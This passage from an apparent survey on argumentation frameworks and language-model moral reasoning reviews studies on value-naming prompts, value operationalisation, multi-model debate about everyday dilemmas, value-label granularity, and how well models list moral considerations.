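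Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, which might do better. Even so, there is little reason to make a language model do a calculation that an ordinary program does exactly. The fact-checking system seems to divide the work more sensibly, with language models reading the text and a program working out what follows.

These systems and problems all concern credibility or abstract symbols, not moral priorities. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) addresses moral questions by adapting the value filter of Wallner and colleagues to select the objections that each person affected by an action could raise. ASPIC+ then compares those objections one against another without adding them up. The paper illustrates the method with a household example.

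### Naming values in a prompt

The remaining studies of language models don't use a PAF or a VAF, so they are relevant to the choice between preferences and values only by analogy.

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested whether naming values in the prompt improves a model's moral decisions. They gave 12 open models moral scenarios from four existing datasets, each with two possible answers. Some prompts asked only for an answer, and some asked for reasons first. Others named a system of values together with an ethical theory, such as Schwartz's ten values and care ethics, which stresses empathy and responsibility in relationships. The rest suggested a way of thinking, such as weighing harms against benefits or reasoning from first principles, without naming any values.

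Asking for reasons improved accuracy, and prompts with more structure improved it further. The biggest gains came from Schwartz's values with care ethics and from reasoning from first principles. The first-principles prompt names no values, so the improvement may have come from structured thinking in general. The prompts also always paired values with an ethical theory, so the experiment can't separate their effects. "Accuracy" means agreement with the answers in the datasets, which a model could achieve without having good reasons.

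Naming a value helps with a new case only if the model can work out what the value requires there. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to turn an abstract value such as loyalty into a precept for the situation, then judge whether each possible action is consistent with that precept. The open models they tested varied widely in performance. They were weakest at abductive moral reasoning, which means inferring the principle or explanation that would best account for a case. This qualifies the claim that values extend to new cases better than bare rankings do, because a model could have the right value and still misjudge what follows from it.

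### Values in debates between models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The researchers chose the dilemmas that had most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each debate, two models each gave a verdict with an explanation, read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48.

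Models that agreed on a verdict also tended to cite the same values, sharing about three out of five. The overlap in values rose by 30 to 60% in debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6 to 17% when the disagreement persisted.

The models may have come to share values because they agreed, rather than the other way around. A model that changes its verdict has to write a new explanation, and it may adopt the other model's values along with the conclusion, much as Owen could borrow Ruth's reasons in court. The labels are also rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labelling model's labels had an overlap of 0.53 with a human judge's for the same explanations, hardly more than the 0.4 to 0.5 between two models that agreed on a verdict.

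Two models can both cite autonomy and empathy but rank them differently, so overlap doesn't measure ranking either. A VAF represents exactly this kind of disagreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two models appealed more often to empathetic dialogue. When the models spoke in turn, the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini depended strongly on who spoke first. Neither kind of framework takes speaking order into account.

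To build a VAF from such debates, a modeller would first have to decide how specific the value labels should be. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o used 2,288 different labels to name the values behind the options in real dilemmas, and the researchers grouped these into a four-level hierarchy. If the labels were very specific, almost every argument would have its own value, and no attacked argument could be acceptable to every audience. Broad labels would force arguments that people would rank differently to share a rank. The amount of agreement in a VAF therefore depends partly on which level of the hierarchy the modeller uses.

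A single argument can also receive several value labels. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives the example of a friend who keeps eating your food without asking. GPT-4o extracted four values from one argument for confronting the friend: respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. The study then ranked a model's values by how early they appeared in its answers. This method is simple, but people often save their best argument for last, and a model might do the same.

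### How well models find the considerations

Both kinds of framework need a list of arguments before anyone can rank the arguments. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that models are better at producing such a list than earlier tests suggested. An existing benchmark, MoReBench, scores a model's discussion of a dilemma against points that philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the list of points themselves.

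| Model | Philosophers' points covered in a discussion | Philosophers' points covered in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |

The models' lists also included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. Some of the low scores on the original benchmark came from how the philosophers had written their points. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of these points failed the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

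The last row of the table is a reason for caution about this measure. LLaMA 3.1 8B is a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its discussions were far worse, but its lists covered slightly more of the philosophers' points. A long list of standard considerations may be enough to score well. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer. A model can list Hal's need, Carla's property and the possibility of repayment without determining which of these arguments should take priority.
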